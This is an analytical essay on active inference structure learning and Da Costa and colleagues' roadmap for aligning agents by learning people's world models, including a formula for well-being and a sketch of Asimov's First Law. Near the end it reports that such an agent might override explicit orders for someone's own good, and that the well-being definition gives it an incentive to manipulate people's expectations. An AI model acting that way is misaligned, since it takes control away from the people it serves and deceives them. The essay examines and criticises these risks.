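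Friston and colleagues didn't run a reinforcement learning program on the same game, so the result doesn't show that their method learns faster. Zaghw and colleagues have since reproduced a similar Pong-like demonstration in Python, and their version matched the original MATLAB code in every test they ran. They say the match verifies the translation but doesn't independently validate the method, and they list comparisons with other programs as a next step.

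### Choosing observations that tell rules apart

In the grid game, the agent explores only after its structure is complete, and in the arcade game it learns the structure from random moves. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, exploration helps the agent decide which model is right. The agent faces three coloured balls, can look at only one at a time, and has to name the correct colour. If the centre ball is red, the correct colour is the left ball's; if it is blue, the right ball's; and if it is green, the correct colour is green.

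The agent has to find this rule in a list of 81 candidates. Any of the three balls could be the cue, and each of the cue's three colours could point to any of the three positions, which gives 3 × 3³ possibilities. The agent chooses where to look and what to answer partly to tell these rules apart. While it is uncertain, it has no preference for correct answers, so it is free to learn from its mistakes. It commits to a rule once the odds in favour of that rule exceed e¹⁶, or about nine million to one.

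Over 64 simulated games, the agent took 19.4 trials on average to find the rule. When it ignored expected information about the rules and the table entries, it took 28.5 trials, and its score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) fell from 150 to 89. With no information seeking, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

These averages don't isolate the value of seeking information about rules, because the main comparison removes two kinds of information gain together. The only evidence for the value of seeking information about rules alone comes from a single game. The full agent settled on the right rule at trial 18, while an agent that sought information about the table entries but not the rules still had two candidate rules after 32 trials.

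In one of the 64 games, the full agent committed to the wrong rule after six trials. Such an error should almost never happen at odds of nine million to one, so the program's probabilities were probably too extreme. A stricter threshold might have prevented this mistake, but it wouldn't make the probabilities more reliable.

The agent also started with far more knowledge than the one on the grid. It already knew about the balls, their colours and the effects of its own actions, and lacked only the table that links these to feedback. That table could take 2⁴³² forms if each combination of states could be either correct or incorrect, but Friston and colleagues reduced these to 81 by assuming certain symmetries. The program assigns probabilities only to these 81 forms, so if the true one were missing, the agent could become confident in a wrong one.

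## Using learned structure to align an agent with people

The programs described so far learned the structure of images, puzzles and games. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and five colleagues propose that an agent could also learn the structure of other agents' world models, including people's. In active inference, an agent's world model contains its preferences. An agent that learned a person's model would therefore learn that person's preferences, and its designers could make it act on them. Da Costa and colleagues posted the paper in September 2024, revised it in August 2025 and call it a roadmap. It contains no experiments of its own.

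### From the 2023 paper to the proposal

Da Costa links structure learning to alignment in a short paper on universal world models, written for a 2024 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The paper starts from work by other researchers, whose agents learned simplified Atari games about as quickly as people do. Those agents searched all programs up to a certain length in the language that generated the game. Outside a game, a designer doesn't know the right language, and the number of possible programs soon becomes too large to search.

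Da Costa asks instead for a class of models that is expressive enough to approximate most interactions between an agent and its surroundings, yet coarse enough to search. Each model should also be interpretable and allow fast perception, learning and action. His candidate keeps the factors, states and paths of the 2023 class, stacks such models in levels, and puts continuous models underneath. A ball on a pool table, for example, follows one simple equation while it rolls and another when it hits a cushion, and a discrete state records which equation applies. Da Costa claims that this class meets all four requirements, but he doesn't test it. He acknowledges that a more expressive class is harder to search, and that current continuous models of this kind can't represent noise with memory, such as gusts of wind.

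Da Costa and colleagues repeat the four requirements and cite the 2023 paper to support two features of their class of models. The first is the distinction between states an agent can and can't control, which matches the controllable paths in the grid game. The second is that the class is sparse enough for a program to "plausibly" search it. They reason that choosing the hidden factors settles most of the causal links. That was true of the grid, where the program never had to compare different arrangements of these links. But the program still needed an arranged training order to find the number of factors, states and paths, and the new class is much larger.

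Da Costa and colleagues also list the 2023 paper among schemes that hold beliefs about more than one structure. This citation fits less well, because the paper's program keeps only the preferred structure from each comparison.

### A spread of belief and a different prior

Da Costa and colleagues treat structure as an unknown, like states and parameters, and want the agent to assign a probability to each candidate structure. Keeping only one candidate gives it all the probability. They warn that this invites overfitting, because several structures can explain the same data equally well.

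Keeping more than one model matters more with people than with grids. Suppose an agent has watched someone close the study door every evening. It gives a probability of 55 per cent to a model in which the person dislikes draughts and 45 per cent to one in which they want privacy. If the agent keeps only the more probable model, it might come in to adjust the heating, whereas keeping both gives it a reason to ask first.

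Da Costa and colleagues survey several ways to represent such a spread, from keeping a few candidates to training a neural network that assembles models piece by piece. They don't choose among these methods, but they suggest a prior over structures that draws on model reduction, information geometry and core knowledge.

Model reduction is the pruning method from the digit example, which they would use to improve the prior once there was enough data. They would use information geometry to give equal prior probability to models that express the same information, and similar probability to similar models. In the grid model, for example, a program could number the nine rows, nine columns and three shapes in about 790 billion ways without changing a single prediction. If a prior counted each numbering as a separate model, it would favour large models merely because they have more numberings. However,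 the usual measures of distance become infinite when two models have different sets of states. Nobody has a practical measure of how far a model is from the same model with one more state, which is the comparison the 2023 procedure makes at every step.

Core knowledge is what human infants seem to know from the start about objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other minds. For instance, agents can affect each other at a distance but objects can't, so if two things interact at a distance, at least one is an agent. Knowledge like this would rule out many structures before any data arrive. Someone still has to write it into the prior, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as an ambitious, ongoing research effort.

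Da Costa and colleagues do not use expected free energy as a prior on models. They still use it to score actions, and suggest that it could also help an agent choose which structures to evaluate next. Earlier the same year, Friston and colleagues, including Da Costa, had used it as a log prior in *From pixels to planning*. The later proposal doesn't discuss the change, but the change avoids the problem of using the same observation in both the evidence and the prior.

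### Evidence that such learning scales

*From pixels to planning* addresses the growing number of columns in the likelihood table. Friston and colleagues stack discrete models in levels, so that one state at a higher level predicts the initial states and paths of a group of lower-level factors. Each group has only one parent, which keeps the tables between levels small. Higher levels cover longer periods. They apply the method to digits, short videos, birdsong, music and Atari-like games.

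They decline to benchmark any of it because, they say, active inference aims to maximise model evidence. Yet they call it "self-evident" that their methods generally learn from fewer examples than existing ones, which only a benchmark could establish. They also supplied some of the structure by hand. For images, they grouped neighbouring pixels into small blocks and kept the 32 strongest patterns in each, so the program didn't have to discover that nearby pixels belong together. Zaghw and colleagues explain that the code that builds the levels passes each group's state upward without any uncertainty, rather than as a spread of belief over possible states.

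*AXIOM* provides better evidence, because it includes baselines. It compares its program with BBF, a reinforcement learning program without an explicit world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks, on ten simple games played for 10,000 steps each. The *AXIOM* program describes each frame as a set of coloured blobs, sorts the blobs into types and learns a stock of simple motions such as falling or bouncing. It adds a component when no existing one explains an observation well enough. Every 500 frames it also tries merging some of its components, and keeps a merge if expected free energy falls.

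The program beat both competitors in six games, sometimes by a wide margin. In the game Hunt it averaged 206 points, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better competitor in two games and lost to both in Cross and Drive, although the researchers write that it at least matched both in every game. It needed at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

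The researchers designed the games themselves, with help from a language model. Each object has a single colour, follows a continuous path and interacts only occasionally, which suits a program that assumes such objects. The researchers acknowledge that they built in these assumptions and that the program didn't discover them. When they also set by hand the distance at which objects interact, the average score rose in nine of the ten games.

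Da Costa and colleagues write that *AXIOM* implements the structure learning principles in their roadmap, but it does so only partly, because it keeps a single model and has no component for another agent's beliefs or preferences. The proposal also relies on a drive to seek information to make agents curious about people. When the researchers removed this drive from *AXIOM*, its average score rose in eight of the ten games, though most of these increases were no larger than the variation between runs.

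### Well-being as model evidence

Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's well-being at a given time as

well-being = ln P(d)

where d is the data the agent has and P is the agent's own model. Harm is the same number with the opposite sign. Being aligned with a person means having high evidence under that person's model, or in other words behaving as the model says things should go. An assistant that finishes a task as intended fits the model, while one that does something harmful is surprising under it. They concede that this is too weak on its own, since a rock at rest also conforms to everyone's model and helps nobody.

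One objection is that predictable misery would count as well-being. Suppose someone with insomnia has come to expect a bad night with 95 per cent probability. A bad night then has a log probability of −0.05 nats and a good night −3.0, so under the formula the bad night is better for them.

Da Costa and colleagues could reply that the model describes how things should ideally go from the person's point of view, which may differ from how they usually go. The person's model would then still give most of its probability to sleep, and every bad night would be a surprise. This works only if some expectations don't adapt to experience. But the proposal also allows preferences to be learned from data, in which case people who had grown used to bad conditions would seem to be doing well. The formula lacks a rule for which expectations may adapt, and the definition needs one.

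Da Costa and colleagues defend the definition by saying that it is fairly established in active inference, and that equations based on it reproduce how biological groups behave under harm. That suggests the quantity is useful for predicting behaviour, but is weak evidence that it measures how well someone's life is going.

The log evidence also depends on how detailed the model is. If a person predicts 100 independent details of their day with 90 per cent confidence each, and all the predictions come true, the log evidence is −10.5 nats. For a second person who does the same with 1,000 details, it is −105. The second person is no worse off, but an agent comparing the two would judge them to be. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and propose to set the level of detail in the agent's model of each person by maximising model evidence. This would find a good description of each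 person but wouldn't put different people on a common scale.

### Asimov's First Law as a formula

To show how an agent might act on such estimates, Da Costa and colleagues sketch the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. They offer it as an illustration and don't recommend building it. The agent chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy, in which the person's harm is the only outside variable that counts:

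G = D[P(harm | a) ‖ P(harm)] + E[−ln P(o | harm)]

The first term is risk, the divergence between the distribution of harm the agent predicts and the one it prefers. A designer would make low harm more probable than high harm in the preferred distribution. The second term is ambiguity, or how unpredictable the agent's observations o remain when the level of harm is known.

Suppose harm can only be low or high. The table gives the risk of two actions under two sets of preferred odds.

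| Action | Preferred odds 95% low, 5% high | Preferred odds 99.9% low, 0.1% high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high harm | 0.021 | 0.367 |
| No chance of high harm | 0.051 | 0.001 |

When the preferred probability of low harm is 95 per cent, the agent chooses the action with a 10 per cent chance of high harm. Apart from a constant, risk equals the expected penalty for high harm minus the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome. The penalty is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats, so a 10 per cent chance of high harm adds 0.29 nats to the risk. The entropy is 0.33 nats, which more than offsets the expected penalty. The agent chooses the other action once the preferred probability of low harm exceeds about 96.3 per cent.

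Stricter preferences reduce this problem but don't remove it, because risk reaches zero only when the predicted odds equal the preferred ones. If the agent prefers a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding high harm, the ideal action carries a one in a thousand chance of high harm, and an action that is certain to be safe scores slightly worse. For several people, Da Costa and colleagues suggest treating each person's harm equally and independently. With 1,000 people, the agent would then ideally expect one of them to suffer high harm. A preference of exactly 100 per cent doesn't work either, because every action with any chance of high harm would have infinite risk and the agent couldn't rank them.

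Ambiguity can also favour the more dangerous action. If the preferred odds are 99 per cent, the 10 per cent gamble has a risk of 0.144 and the safe action has a risk of 0.010. If the person's reactions would mislead the agent 1 per cent of the time after the gamble and 10 per cent of the time after the safe action, ambiguity adds 0.056 to the gamble's score and 0.325 to the safe action's, for totals of 0.200 and 0.335. The agent takes the gamble, which has the lower total because the person's reactions to it are less ambiguous.

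Da Costa and colleagues say that minimising expected free energy promotes caution, but the example suggests that this depends heavily on the numbers the designer chooses. A simple change would be to score actions by the average log preference alone, without the entropy or the ambiguity. The agent would then choose the safe action whenever the preferred odds favoured low harm even slightly, but it would lose its built-in reason to find out how people are doing.

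Asimov's other laws require a robot to obey orders and to protect itself. Da Costa and colleagues expect an agent to learn both behaviors from the first law, because disobedience causes harm by their definition and a destroyed robot can't prevent harm. The agent would then obey only as long as obedience served the person's estimated well-being. They accept that it might override explicit orders for someone's own good. They suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough, but don't say how anyone would establish that it does.

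### Telling preferences from beliefs

All of this requires the agent to infer a person's model from their behaviour, which usually reflects both beliefs and preferences. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a dog might give a bite a 50 per cent chance and a loss of 2 nats, or a 10 per cent chance and a loss of 10 nats. The expected loss is 1 nat in both cases, so the person crosses either way. A helpful agent would need to know which is true, because telling the person that the dog is friendly may be enough to reassure them in the first case but not in the second.

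Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions, and showed that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. One of these is that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that behaviour alone can't provide.

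This is a serious problem for the proposal, because model evidence itself favours simple explanations that fit the data. Active inference supplies one of the missing assumptions, that people choose actions by minimising expected free energy. This specifies the planner and rules out many of the absurd explanations. But it doesn't settle the case of the dog, and if the assumption is wrong, the agent will mistake some of people's errors for what they want.

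Better data could help. The agent could ask questions, an ability Da Costa and colleagues emphasise, or watch how someone behaves after they learn that the dog wears a muzzle. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers some encouragement about inferring beliefs, because it proves that an observer can extract a model of the environment from the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent. However, the method relies on giving the observed agent known goals, whereas an agent observing a person has to work out the person's goals too. Core knowledge about other minds might provide the remaining assumptions, but then the agent's interpretation of people would depend on what its designers wrote into the prior.

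Da Costa and colleagues also point to computational psychiatry, where researchers routinely select the model that best explains a patient's choices. This shows that the basic method works when researchers can list a few candidate models and design the task to tell them apart, but an agent in someone's home would have neither advantage.

An agent can model a person correctly without being kind to them. Da Costa and colleagues note that a competitor could use the same understanding to manipulate or deceive, and that a benevolent agent might still tell white lies. Their definition of well-being adds to the incentive to manipulate, because an agent can raise a person's model evidence by changing what the person expects instead of improving their circumstances.

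Da Costa and colleagues also describe how agents could be aligned without understanding other minds. Gut bacteria are broadly aligned with their host without modelling it, and in some simulations whole populations come to share one model and one set of preferences, though perhaps only over evolutionary time. An agent that does have to understand people would find this much easier if it had the same kind of model as they do, because it could then use its model of itself. But artificial agents and people probably have different kinds of model, and the researchers write that the ability to represent agents with different models "remains to be developed".
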